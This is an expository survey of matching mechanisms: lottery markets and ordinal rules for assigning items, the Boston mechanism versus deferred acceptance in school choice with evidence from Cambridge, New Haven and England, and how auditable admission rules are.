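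An ordinal rule that treats equals equally must give everybody the same lottery, with a 1% chance of the first kind, 97% of the second and 2% of the third. Suppose the second kind is worth 0.01 to the minority and 0.99 to the majority. If each person has one token to spend, the market clears when the first kind costs about 1.031 tokens, the second about 1.020 and the third nothing. Each member of the minority spends the whole token on the first kind and has a 97% chance of getting it. The majority buy the second kind and the little that is left of the first.

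| Expected utility | Equal chances | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (1%) | 0.0197 | 0.9703 |
| Majority (99%) | 0.9703 | 0.9703 |
| Average | 0.9608 | 0.9703 |

The minority's utility is almost 50 times as high in the market, and the majority lose nothing. But average utility rises by only 1%, because the minority is so small. The loss from using rankings therefore depends greatly on whether we measure it by total utility or by the worst-treated person's utility.

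### Measuring the loss

*A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) examines by what factor any one person's utility can fall short of what they would get under the Nash bargaining solution. Here, that solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over receiving a random item. The unit and the zero of a person's utility don't affect which lotteries it selects.

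For every ordinal rule, this factor can be at least n − 1. Suppose there are 11 people. Ten of them rank a first, and each has a different second choice. Nine of them like their second choice almost as much as a, while the tenth cares only about a. The eleventh person likes everything except a equally. The Nash solution gives a to the person who cares only about a, and gives everyone else an item worth about 1 to them. An ordinal rule can't tell which of the ten cares only about a. It gives at least one of them at most a 1/10 chance of a, and this may be the person who cares about nothing else. For random serial dictatorship, the factor can reach n.

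Here too, the loss in total welfare is small. If the organiser gives item a to one of the ten at random and gives the other nine their second choices, expected welfare is about 10.1, compared with 11 for the best assignment.

But welfare can also fall a long way. Suppose 100 people rank 100 items in the same order. The first person values only the top item at almost 1, the second values the top two at almost 1, and so on up to the tenth, who values the top ten at almost 1. The remaining 90 people value only the top item at almost 1, and all other values are almost 0. The best assignment has a welfare of about 10. Giving everyone an equal chance at each item has an expected welfare of about (1 + 2 + … + 10 + 90)/100 = 1.45.

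Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, prove that random serial dictatorship with n people always achieves at least a constant times 1/√n of the best welfare, whether each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 or sum to 1. On the scale from 0 to 1, the worst cases are those in which each person values every item at almost 1 or almost 0. Suppose the best assignment gives k people an item worth about 1 to them. Each pick can break at most two of these matches, the picker's own and that of the person whose item they take. After l picks, at least k − 2l matches remain, so the next picker belongs to one of them, and gets an item worth about 1, with probability at least (k − 2l)/n. Adding up these probabilities gives an expected welfare of at least about k²/(4n). It is also at least 1, because the first picker gets their favourite item. The larger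 of these two bounds, divided by the best welfare of about k, is smallest at k = 2√n, where it equals 1/(2√n), or 5% for 100 people.

No ordinal rule can do better by more than a constant factor, even with honest reports, and neither can any truthful rule that uses numbers. Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2015), in *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, extend the limit to rules that aren't truthful. They study equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing their own report. In the worst equilibrium, every rule loses a factor of at least order √n, even if it collects numbers. Random serial dictatorship and the eating rule both achieve this order. If the rule uses no randomness and each person's utilities sum to 1, the factor is at least of order n².

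Christodoulou and colleagues conclude that a planner who wants to maximise welfare gains nothing by asking for more than rankings. But their argument concerns only how fast the worst-case loss grows with the number of people. With three people and utilities from 0 to 1, the best ordinal rule guarantees 2/3 of the highest possible welfare, while a truthful rule from Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues that uses people's reported utilities guarantees 0.699.

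### Manipulation and the search for prices

When only a few people take part in Hylland and Zeckhauser's market, they can gain by lying. In another example, three people value a at 100 and c at 0, and they value b at 90, 60 and 10. If all are honest, the person who values b at 60 gets a 47% chance of a and an 11% chance of b, for an expected utility of 53.3. If this person instead claims to value b at about 77, the price of b rises, so the person who likes b most can afford less of it, and the middle person's chance of b rises to 24%. The price of a falls, so the person who cares mainly about a buys more, and the middle person's chance of a drops to 41%. The middle person's expected utility still rises to 55.0.

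This influence shrinks as the market grows. If each position has 27 places and 81 people value b at 90, 89, 88 and so on down to 10, any misreport would leave the person who values b at 60 worse off.

No redesign can remove the problem entirely. *Allocation of Divisible Goods Under Lexicographic Preferences* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2012) reports that Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that no strategy-proof rule can both treat equals equally and always be Pareto efficient in expected utility, even if it asks people for their utilities. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem has the same form and requires a weaker kind of efficiency, but it covers only rules that use rankings.

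Finding the prices is also difficult. Hylland and Zeckhauser noted that raising an item's price can increase demand for it. Suppose a costs 2 and b costs 0.5, and a person with one token buys a 1/3 chance of a and a 2/3 chance of b. If the price of b rises to 0.8, the person can afford only a 1/6 chance of a, and needs a 5/6 chance of b for the chances to add up to 1. Hylland and Zeckhauser expected trial and error to work in practice. Panageas and colleagues report that computing even approximate prices is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of equilibrium problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Garg and colleagues write that even markets with four or five people are difficult to solve. A fast method exists if each person values items at only two levels.

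Panageas and colleagues prefer to maximise the product of people's utilities directly. This requires no search for market-clearing prices, and existing software has solved problems with 2,000 participants on each side in an hour. But people may envy each other's lotteries, which can't happen in the market.

Zhou's theorem still allows rules that are truthful but only approximately efficient. In the rule for three people by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, a person chosen at random reports a value x for their middle item on a scale from 0 to 1. This person gets their best item with probability (6 − 2x³)/8, the middle one with probability (1 + 3x²)/8, and otherwise the worst. As with the quadratic lottery in voting, these probabilities make it best to report x honestly. Another person chosen at random then picks from the two remaining items.

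Abebe and colleagues start from a truthful rule that gives each person only a fraction of their chances in the assignment that maximises the product of utilities. The fraction is the product of the other people's utilities in that assignment, divided by what this product would be if the person were absent. The person's utility then equals the product of everyone's utilities divided by a number they can't influence, so they do best if the organiser maximises the true product. The fraction is never below 1/e, or 37%, but the person otherwise gets nothing, which is unacceptable if everybody needs a house. Abebe and colleagues therefore apply the rule to a random half of the people, with half of every item, and then use the shares they held back to raise each of these people's chance of getting an item to 1, adding random items. They then repeat the procedure for the other people.

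The resulting rule is truthful, and its shortfall from the Nash benchmark grows more slowly than any power of n. The shortfall is proven to be at most a factor of 4e, about 10.9, times a number that accounts for how some people can do worse under the benchmark when competitors leave. This number was at most 1 in every case Abebe and colleagues simulated. If it is 1, the guarantee is better than the n − 1 limit on ordinal rules only when there are at least 12 people.

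### Comparing lotteries from the top down

Other researchers still use only rankings but make a different assumption about how people compare lotteries. Under stochastic dominance, most pairs of lotteries are incomparable. Schulman and Vazirani assume that people compare lotteries lexicographically: they prefer the one with the higher chance of their favourite item, and if those chances are equal, the one with the higher chance of their second favourite, and so on. Any two different lotteries can then be compared, and if one dominates the other, people prefer the dominant one.

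Under this assumption the eating rule is strategy-proof, Pareto efficient and envy-free. Carol no longer gains by lying, because the lie lowers her chance of b from 3/4 to 1/2, and no gain further down her ranking can make up for that. Anyone who delays eating their favourite cake ends up with less of it, provided each cake is big enough that one person can't finish it early. If only half a cake of Carol's favourite existed and nobody else wanted it, she could eat something popular first and still get all of her favourite. If there are at least ten copies of each item, no group of ten people can gain by lying together.

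This assumption is strong, like the assumption that one item outweighs all lower ones together. Someone who compares lotteries lexicographically prefers a 51% chance of their favourite and a 49% chance of their last choice to a 50% chance of each of their top two. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's first example, the third person would refuse to take b for certain, because that would mean giving up a 1/3 chance of a. The results therefore depend on assuming that nobody has the moderate preferences that made trade worthwhile in the market.

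Chakrabarty and Swamy propose a way to measure welfare from rankings alone. For each k, they count the people who get one of their top k items and compare this with the highest number any assignment could achieve. An assignment has a rank approximation of 2 if it reaches at least half of this maximum for every k. Such an assignment also achieves at least half of the best total score under every scoring rule, including Borda's. This holds because the total score is the sum over k of the drop in points from rank k to rank k + 1 multiplied by the number of people with a top-k item.

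A rank approximation of 2 is provably always achievable, and no deterministic rule can guarantee less. One simple way to achieve it is to hand out items in rounds. In round k, everyone still without an item asks for their k-th choice, and the organiser gives each available item to one of the people who ask for it. After round k, anyone without an item has had all their top k choices go to others, so at least half as many people have a top-k choice as any assignment could manage. Random serial dictatorship and the eating rule can fall short by a factor of order √n.

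The measure assumes that a given rank is worth the same to everyone. In the example with 1%, 97% and 2%, everyone ranks the items the same way, so the measure gives every assignment a perfect score.

Handing out items in rounds also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe how Harvard College assigned first-year students to houses by random order in 1975 and 1976. Few students got their first choice, and administrators thought students cared much more about the difference between their first and second choices than between their second and third. In 1977 they switched to rounds. Students then had a reason not to list a popular favourite, and administrators believed that many left one off.

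Chakrabarty and Swamy call a rule lex-truthful if no lie gives a person a lexicographically better lottery than the truth. They show that a lex-truthful rule can agree with their 2-approximation as often as we like, for example 99.9% of the time. One way to do this is to replace the rounds, in one case out of 1,000, with a lottery in which moving an item down one's list lowers the chance of getting it. With lexicographic preferences, this tiny loss of chance outweighs any gain from a safer choice. But most students would accept a tiny loss in return for a much better chance of their second choice, so the change would probably not have stopped the strategic listing at Harvard.

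## School admissions: the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance

A city that lets families choose among its public schools can't charge more for the popular ones, so it faces much the same problem as a college assigning dormitory rooms. But a school has many seats, and it gives some applicants priority, usually siblings of current students and children who live nearby. Many applicants have equal priority, so lotteries break ties. Families submit ranked lists of schools, and two rules for processing them are widely used.

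### How the two rules work

The Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, assigns places in rounds, as Harvard did with its houses from 1977. In each round, students still without a place apply to the next school on their list. Each school accepts that round's applicants in order of priority until it is full, and these acceptances are final.

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962, starts the same way, but each school only holds its applicants provisionally. A student whom one school turns away applies to the next school on their list. That school compares the newcomer with the students it is holding and keeps those with the highest priority, even if that means turning away someone it had held. Acceptances become final when no rejected student has a school left to apply to.

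*Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) gives an example with three schools, a, b and c, with one seat each. Alice ranks them b, a, c, while Bob and Carol both rank them a, b, c. School a gives priority to Alice, then Carol, then Bob. School b gives priority to Bob, then Alice, then Carol.

Under deferred acceptance, Alice applies to b, and Bob and Carol apply to a. School a holds Carol. Bob then applies to b and displaces Alice, who applies to a and displaces Carol. Carol applies to b, where Bob has priority over her, and ends up at c. Alice and Bob, now at a and b, would each prefer the other's school. If they swapped, however, Bob would be at a even though Carol prefers a to c and has higher priority there than he does. Economists call this justified envy. Deferred acceptance never causes it, and Gale and Shapley proved that every student does at least as well as in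 any other assignment that avoids both justified envy and wasted seats.

Under the Boston mechanism with honest lists, Alice gets b and Carol gets a in the first round. Bob has the highest priority at b, but b is full by the time he applies, so he gets c. He would have got b if he had listed it first. Under deferred acceptance, he loses nothing by listing a first, because b chooses between him and Alice by priority alone, no matter when he applies. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students. If schools have no priorities and one lottery orders all the students, deferred acceptance gives the same result as random serial dictatorship.

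Under the Boston mechanism, students who know everyone else's list can adjust their own. Bob lists b first, Alice sees that she can't get b and lists a first, and Carol is left with c, just as under deferred acceptance. Che and colleagues report a 2006 proof by Ergin and Sönmez that the equilibrium assignments are exactly those without justified envy or wasted seats, if students know all preferences and priorities and every school ranks students without ties. Under these conditions, no equilibrium is better for students than deferred acceptance. The case for the Boston mechanism therefore depends on ties, lotteries and uncertainty about other applicants.

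### A first choice as a bet

Suppose the schools have no priorities and all three students rank them a, b, c. Alice and Bob value the schools at 1, 0.2 and 0, while Carol values them at 1, 0.8 and 0. Every assignment of the three seats is Pareto efficient and free of justified envy, so neither standard can be used to choose between assignments.

Under deferred acceptance with a fair lottery, all three submit the same list and have a one in three chance of each school. Under the Boston mechanism, Carol does better by listing b first:

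| | Deferred acceptance | Expected value | Boston mechanism | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 chance of each school | 0.4 | 1/2 chance of a, 1/2 of c | 0.5 |
| Bob | 1/3 chance of each school | 0.4 | 1/2 chance of a, 1/2 of c | 0.5 |
| Carol | 1/3 chance of each school | 0.6 | b for certain | 0.8 |

This is an equilibrium because no student would gain by listing a different school first. If Carol listed a first, all three would enter a lottery for a and the two losers would enter another for b, so she would expect 0.6 instead of 0.8. If Alice listed b first, she and Carol would each have an even chance of getting it. If Alice lost, she would get c, because Bob would already have a, so she would expect 0.1 instead of 0.5. The same is true of Bob. Anyone who listed c first would get 0. Listing a first is best for Alice and Bob whatever the others do, so every equilibrium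 leads to the same result.

A student in Carol's position who values b at v gets v by listing b first and expects (1 + v)/3 by listing a first. Listing b first is better if v is more than 1/2, the same threshold as in Hylland and Zeckhauser's token market for three people. Listing b first therefore shows that she values b more than half as much as a, although her list contains no numbers.

### When everyone gains

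*Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2011) proves that this result holds generally under two main conditions, that all students rank the schools in the same order and that the schools have no priorities. Each student's utilities are private and come from a distribution that everyone knows. In any equilibrium in which students with the same utilities behave alike, every student's expected utility is at least as high under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance.

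The proof uses the fact that a student can imitate a random applicant by drawing utilities from the known distribution and submitting the list someone with those utilities would submit. This gives the student the average applicant's chance at each school, which is the school's seats divided by the number of students. Deferred acceptance gives every student these same chances. The student's equilibrium list must be at least as good as imitating, or the student would imitate instead.

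For example, suppose each of three students is equally likely to value b at 0.2 or at 0.8, and nobody knows the others' values. In equilibrium under the Boston mechanism, students who value b at 0.2 always list a first, while those who value it at 0.8 list b first with probability 2/3. If they always listed b first, they would compete with one another for it too often. Students who value b at 0.2 have an expected utility of 0.51, compared with 0.4 under deferred acceptance. Those who value it at 0.8 have an expected utility of 0.6 under both mechanisms.

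This guarantee holds on average over the rivals a student might face. If everyone knows that Alice values b at 0.2 and that Bob and Carol value it at 0.8, then in one equilibrium Carol lists b first and gets 0.8. Bob's best reply is to list a first, which is worth 0.5 to him, less than the 0.6 he would expect from deferred acceptance. Akyol, Hafalir and Miralles (2023), in *Bayesian School Choice*, study three students and two schools and find no general guarantee in any asymmetric case. Deferred acceptance can even be better for everyone in situations very close to those where earlier work favoured the Boston mechanism.

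The guarantee also fails when there are priorities. *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare* (Troyan, 2012) shows this with an example like the following. Alice has priority at b, and each student values b at 0.9 with probability 1/10 and at 0.2 otherwise. If Alice values b at 0.9, her best choice under the Boston mechanism is to list b first and get it for certain. Under deferred acceptance she can try for a without giving up her claim to b, so she expects 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.93. Troyan proves that if any student is sure of a place at one school but not at another, there are preferences for which some students are strictly better off under deferred acceptance.

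The result holds again if we calculate each student's expected utility before they learn their own utilities and priorities. Troyan calls this the ex-ante view, as opposed to the interim view, in which students already know both. If all students rank the schools alike and their priorities are independent draws from the same distribution, the Boston mechanism is at least as good ex ante for everyone as any strategy-proof rule that treats students alike, whatever the priorities are. This may appeal to a school board choosing a rule for many years, but it's less persuasive to a family that already lives next to a good school, because that family can lose even if the average rises.

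When priorities depend on where families live, the loss of priority under the Boston mechanism can also help other students. In the 2009 version of their paper, Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda consider six students from three neighbourhoods. Under deferred acceptance, a student from the neighbourhood with the worst school has a 20% chance of a place at the best one. The Boston mechanism raises this to 25%, because one student from the middle neighbourhood settles for the local school instead of competing for the best one.

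### Estimates from Cambridge

*Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2018) studies kindergarten admissions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 2004 to 2008. About 400 students a year could each list up to three programmes from 13 schools. The city used the Boston mechanism and gave priority to siblings and to children applying to one of the two schools closest to home.

Agarwal and Somaini first tested whether families avoid listing schools they are unlikely to get into. Families living just inside and just outside the area where a school is one of their two closest should like it about equally, but only those inside have priority there. Families just outside were 5.75 percentage points less likely to list the school first. The drop was 7.3 points at competitive schools and 2.1 points at the others, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. There was no drop at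 the line where a school goes from closest to second closest, where priority doesn't change. Families might have chosen their homes with priorities in mind, but house prices and the number of families on each side showed no sign of this.

They then estimated the families' utilities. Past applications show what chance each possible list gives a student at each school, so submitting a list amounts to choosing a lottery. If a family chooses the lottery it likes best, no other available lottery can have a higher expected utility for that family, which limits what its utilities could be. Agarwal and Somaini combined this information across families and measured utility by the extra distance a family would travel to a school it preferred.

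According to these estimates, 83% of students got the school they listed first, but only 72% got their true favourite. About a quarter of students liked the Graham & Parks school best, while about one in seven listed it first. A city that treated listed first choices as true favourites would underestimate demand for Graham & Parks and overestimate how many students got their favourite school.

Finally, they simulated deferred acceptance for families with the same utilities. The result depends on how well families know their chances:

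| Assumption about families | Average advantage of the Boston mechanism |
|---|---|
| They know their true chances | 0.078 miles |
| They know the chances only roughly | 0.035 miles |
| They rely on the previous year's chances | 0.032 miles |
| They all list schools honestly | −0.065 miles |

The largest gain is 0.078 miles (about 125 metres), in a city where the average school is 1.9 miles from a student's home. The third estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. None of these figures includes the time parents spend finding out which schools are hard to get into. If the lists are truthful, deferred acceptance is better on average because it places more students in their second to fifth choices.

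In another version, Agarwal and Somaini allowed for both honest and strategic families, and estimated that about a third were honest. Both groups did better under the Boston mechanism, the honest families slightly, by 0.024 miles, and the strategic ones by 0.094. Honest families were more likely than strategic families with the same preferences to get their favourite school, because some strategic families chose not to compete for it. But the honest families were about half as likely to get their second choice. Among students who paid for their school lunches, and so faced the strongest competition, about 17% of the honest ones got no place in the main round, compared with 6% of the strategic ones.

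### Families who misjudge their chances

Strategic lists accurately reveal how strongly families prefer a school only if the families know their chances of admission. For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman surveyed participants in New Haven, Connecticut, about their chances instead of assuming that they knew them. Che and colleagues report that the answers were off by 37 percentage points on average, and that many families didn't realise that listing a school lower reduces the chance of getting in.

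These errors change which rule gives higher average welfare. Replacing New Haven's manipulable rule with deferred acceptance would lower average welfare if families knew their chances of admission, but would raise it given the beliefs they reported. Researchers in Amsterdam found the same reversal after accounting for families' strategic mistakes. By contrast, Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, estimate that a switch to deferred acceptance in Barcelona would lower average welfare by 1,020 euros. They allow families to differ in sophistication, but infer this from applications rather than a survey of beliefs. The New Haven and Amsterdam studies seem the better guide because they account for mistakes directly, although each covers only one city.

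In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the participants' preferences, so misreporting is easy to detect. Che and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Sönmez in which about 80% of participants misreported under the Boston mechanism. They cite another in which participants with lower cognitive ability were more likely to end up at worse schools under manipulable rules. They also note that many people misreport even under strategy-proof rules.

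The Boston mechanism does better in experiments where students' tastes differ. In *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, Featherstone and Niederle studied a symmetric setting in which participants knew only their own preferences. Honest lists can be an equilibrium under the Boston mechanism in that setting, and it was more efficient than deferred acceptance both in theory and in the laboratory. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) was the first such experiment to recruit parents, but it compared deferred acceptance with two manipulable rules other than the Boston mechanism.

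### Why Boston and England gave it up

Boston replaced its mechanism with deferred acceptance in 2005. Researchers had found that up to 20% of applicants listed two oversubscribed schools first and second, although such a school almost never has seats left for students who list it second. Superintendent Thomas Payzant wrote that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategize well. Some parents already shared tactics, and one group advised its members to find a school they liked with spare places and list it first. Other parents opposed the change, and one told a public hearing that it "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize".

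Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reply that strategic families can help honest ones. Suppose that each school in the three-student example has two seats, and that there are two students like each of Alice, Bob and Carol, one honest and one strategic. Only the strategic Carol lists b first. The other five students each have a 2/5 chance of a, a 1/5 chance of b and a 2/5 chance of c. The four students like Alice and Bob expect 0.44, up from 0.4 under deferred acceptance. The honest Carol, who would have done better by listing b first, expects 0.56, down from 0.6.

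Families with a private alternative have another advantage. If Carol had a private-school place that she valued at more than 0.6, she could risk listing a first, since she would still have that place if she lost both lotteries. Alice and Bob would then be back at 0.4. Che and colleagues report that only 4% of schools in Barcelona are private, but 14% of families who made risky applications enrolled in one after missing their preferred public school. In New Haven, students with outside options were more likely to list popular schools. This difference disappeared when the city adopted deferred acceptance.

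England banned the Boston mechanism, known there as "first preference first", in an admissions code that took effect in February 2007, and local authorities had to comply by September 2008. An official had objected in 2006 that "those who get it wrong or don't understand, lose out". *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance* (Terrier, Pathak and Ren, 2026) compares the 16 local authorities that had to switch with 49 that already used deferred acceptance. It finds that the ban reduced school quality more for poorer students than for better-off ones, mainly because fewer poorer students got into selective schools, which admit by entrance test.

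Terrier and colleagues' 2025 draft measures a school's quality by its value-added, meaning its contribution to students' success in national exams. After the ban, the value-added of the schools that poorer students attended fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to that of the schools better-off students attended, and by 1.3 points in areas with strong competition for places. In those areas, poorer students' chance of attending a selective school fell by 2.5 points. This is probably because better-off parents had avoided the most competitive schools when a failed first choice hurt their child's chances at other schools, and began listing them once it no longer did.

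The effects are small, and the gap in exam results between the two groups didn't widen. The data also lack individual families' preferences, so they don't show whether poorer families were less satisfied with their schools. Still, the study follows an actual change of rule, while the estimates for Cambridge, New Haven and Barcelona come from simulations. Together with the Cambridge results, it suggests that honest or inexperienced families don't always lose under the Boston mechanism, which rewards anyone who lists a top school that others have avoided.

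### How much a better rule could add

Evidence from New York gives a rough upper limit on how much another rule could improve on deferred acceptance. Che and colleagues describe a study of the city's move in 2003 from uncoordinated high school admissions to deferred acceptance. The study estimated students' utilities and calculated how much welfare would rise if students moved from their neighbourhood schools to the assignment that maximises total utility. Deferred acceptance achieved about 80% of this gain, and the old system at most 35%. Any other rule, whether or not it asks students for numerical utilities, could therefore add at most the remaining 20% or so, and probably less, because the maximising assignment ignores students' incentives to misreport.

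Eraslan, Fox and He (2026), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, estimate how much using utilities could improve school assignments in Seattle, with data on 898 students and 11 high schools. With each student's best school at 1 and worst at 0, the assignment with the highest total utility beats the eating rule, which uses only rankings, by 0.053 per student. This is like moving 5.3 percentage points of probability from a student's worst school to their best. If no student may prefer another's lottery, 79% of the gain remains. A token market with equal budgets gains only 0.002 over the eating rule. Eraslan, Fox and colleagues (2022) earlier estimated that deferred acceptance with a random lottery did slightly better than the eating rule, so the gains over deferred acceptance would probably be similar.

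Students' average rank, the average position of their assigned schools on their own lists, is a cruder measure because it ignores how strongly they prefer one school to another. Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, compares the two rules on this measure, assuming honest lists, random tastes and as many one-seat schools as students. A student who gets their fifth choice has made five applications, so the average rank equals the number of applications per student. Deferred acceptance ends when every school has received an application. Each application goes to a more or less random school, so the process is like buying cereal boxes until one has every coupon in a series. With n schools, it takes about n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) applications, or 9.8 per student for 10,000 schools.

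In Ortega's simulations with 10,000 students, the average rank was 9.74 under deferred acceptance and 8.44 under the Boston mechanism. Ortega proves that the ratio of these averages approaches 1 as the market grows. When students rank schools honestly, the Boston mechanism is Pareto efficient and deferred acceptance is not, but in very large markets of this kind the difference hardly affects the average rank.

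Che and colleagues describe a compromise called choice-augmented deferred acceptance. Students rank all the schools and also name one as their target. The city runs deferred acceptance, but when students tie on priority at a school, those who named it as their target go ahead of those who didn't. Priorities still come first, and students always do best to rank the schools honestly. In the three-student example, Alice and Bob name a and Carol names b. Carol loses to them at a and then beats the loser of their lottery at b, so the expected values are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, even though all three rank the schools honestly. Families still have to guess which school to name, but a bad guess can hurt them only where a lottery would otherwise have decided.

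## Checking that an announced admission rule was followed

A city can choose its admission rule carefully and then not follow it. In Chicago, children can attend their neighbourhood elementary school without applying. For any other public school they must apply through a central office, which fills most of these places by lottery. The Chicago Board of Education Office of Inspector General's *Annual Report* (2019) describes an audit of more than 18,200 such admissions for the 2016–17 school year, of which nearly 6,900, or 38%, failed.

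In most of these cases the student had applied directly to a school, bypassing the central office. Some principals screened applicants by grades or attendance, which the rules forbid, and one admitted her four children, a niece and a nephew. Many principals didn't know the rules, which were spread over several documents. Only six of these cases involved students jumping ahead of others on a waiting list. At eight of the most competitive kindergartens, 69 children got in without going through the central office, while more than 1,700 who had applied properly were on waiting lists.

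The auditors could find these cases because they knew who had enrolled and who had applied. A family on a waiting list knew only its own application and result, and an honest lottery could have produced the same result.

Sometimes one family's information is enough to reveal an error. Möller (2026) recounts in *Transparent matching mechanisms* how Boston wrongly rejected dozens of students from its most prestigious exam schools in 2020. A tutor discovered the error by noticing that a student's grades didn't match the official admission score. A similar error occurred in 2023, despite an external audit. But most families have no such document to compare with their result, and whether they can detect an error depends on the admission rule.

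### How many people must compare notes

In *Auditability in School Choice*, Grigoryan and Möller (2024) measure how much information applicants would have to share to detect a deviation, meaning any assignment other than the one the announced rule produces. Each applicant knows their own ranking of the schools, their priority score at each school and the place they received. A group detects a deviation if the rule could not have given its members the places they received, whatever the applicants outside the group reported.

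For each possible deviation, we find the smallest group that can detect it. The rule's auditability index is the largest of these sizes, over all possible reports and all deviations. If the index is 2, then whenever the rule is broken, some pair of applicants can detect it. If the index equals the number of applicants, N, only all the applicants together can detect some deviations.

Suppose an admissions office announces that Alice, Bob and Carol will choose in that order among schools a, b and c, which have one seat each. Alice likes c best, and Bob and Carol both rank the schools a, b, c. Alice should get c, Bob a and Carol b, but the office gives a to Carol and b to Bob. None of them can detect this alone, because Bob might think Alice took a, and Carol might think nobody before her wanted it. If Bob and Carol compare notes, they see that Carol got the school Bob wanted, even though he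 was ahead of her in the order.

When people choose schools in a fixed, known order and someone gets the wrong school, two people can always show the error together. One is the first person in the order who got the wrong school. Everyone earlier got the right one, so this person should have had their favourite among the remaining schools. The other is whoever holds that favourite, who comes later in the order.

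The Boston mechanism also has an index of 2. If the rule was broken, there is a first round in which a student should have won a seat but didn't. Whoever has that seat instead either ranked the school lower than the student did, or ranked it in the same position and has a lower priority score there. The two students' lists and their priority scores at that school are enough to show the violation.

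Even with an index of 2, the two people who can prove an error together have to find each other. Among 10,000 applicants there are about 50 million pairs, and perhaps only one of them can prove the error. The student who lost a place can at least start with the students admitted to the school they wanted.

### Why deferred acceptance can require everyone

Deferred acceptance has an index of N. A version of Grigoryan and Möller's proof with three students shows why:

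| | Ranking | Score at a | Score at b | Score at c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | a, b, c | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| Bob | b, a, c | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Carol | c, a, b | 80 | 80 | 90 |

Each student applies to a different school, so everyone should get their first choice. Suppose that the office instead gives b to Alice and a to Bob, so that both get their second choice. No pair can prove that this is wrong:

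- Alice and Carol can't rule out that Bob listed a first. He would have beaten Alice there, and she would have gone to b.
- Bob and Carol can't rule out that Alice listed b first and beat Bob there.
- Alice and Bob know that they would both gain by swapping, but Carol might have listed a first and c second. She would have displaced Alice from a, Alice would have displaced Bob from b, and Bob would have displaced Carol from a. Carol would then have gone to c, where she is now.

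The same argument works for any number of students, because any one missing student could have started such a chain. With 1,000 students, 999 could share everything they know and still not detect the deviation. Publishing all the scores wouldn't help, because the argument changes only the missing student's list. According to *A Theory of Auditability*, discussed below, Gonczarowski and Thomas study how one report can change a matching, as well as a related notion of verifiability.

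Some deviations are much easier to detect. If the office gave Carol's seat at c to Alice, Carol could show that she wanted c and had the higher score. Deferred acceptance never causes this kind of justified envy, so two people are always enough to expose any deviation that does. Only deviations without justified envy can require larger groups.

Grigoryan and Möller report that the top trading cycles rule also has an index of N, so the index does not distinguish it from deferred acceptance. Under top trading cycles, each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there, and each student points to their favourite remaining school. Whenever these arrows form a closed loop, every student in it gets the school they point to and leaves. Students thus trade their priorities. The rule is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient, but it can cause justified envy. In 2005 Boston chose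 deferred acceptance over top trading cycles, partly because the committee thought that trading behind the scenes made assignments less transparent.

*A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (2024) studies a family of rules, from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance, that differ in how many choices students go through before acceptances become final. Making acceptances final after every two choices, instead of after each one, is enough to raise the index from 2 to N. Rules with an index of 1, under which one person can always detect a deviation, violate very basic standards of efficiency.

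All these rules use only rankings and priorities, so asking only for rankings does not by itself make a procedure easy to audit. This is consistent with Pycia and Ünver's theorem, which says that a strategy-proof rule that is simple to audit must be ordinal, but doesn't imply that every ordinal rule is simple to audit. Their definition of an audit also differs from the index.

### The same difference among auctions

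In an auction, people report numbers, and the index still varies from 2 to N. Suppose three people submit sealed bids of 100, 80 and 60 for a painting in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The winner can check the price without anyone's help. If the seller gives the painting to somebody else, that person and the highest bidder can prove that the rule was broken by comparing their bids, so the index is 2.

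In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Suppose that bid is 80 but the seller charges 90. The winner and the person who bid 80 can't prove that this is wrong, because another loser might have bid 90. All the losers must reveal their bids to rule that out, so the index, the number of people needed to prove the error, is N, the total number of bidders.

First-price auctions give bidders a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, whereas second-price auctions are strategy-proof. The Boston mechanism likewise gives applicants a reason to misreport their rankings, while deferred acceptance does not. But letting applicants choose in a fixed order is both strategy-proof and easy to audit, so a designer doesn't always have to give up one property for the other.

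Grigoryan and Möller also interpret the index as a measure of privacy. An office could remove all doubt by publishing all the reports, but families may not want their lists or scores made public. A lower index means fewer people have to reveal theirs to expose a deviation. Researchers have designed cryptographic protocols that let people check an auction's result while bids stay private. The index applies where such protocols are unavailable or impractical.

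The index assumes that priority scores are correct and that the group knows the announced rule. It would not have helped with Boston's error in 2020, when a student's official admission score didn't match their grades. In Chicago, many people involved didn't know the rules. An auditor with complete records doesn't need applicants to share information with each other.

### Settling a challenge with one comparison

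Pycia and Ünver connect auditing to Arrow's independence condition, which requires society's ranking of any two outcomes to depend only on how each person ranks those two. If a rule always picks the top outcome in a social ranking that meets this condition, an auditor can compare the chosen outcome with any other without asking how people rank the rest. According to Möller's summary of their result, one person's comparison of the two outcomes can be enough when the rule is efficient and group strategy-proof.

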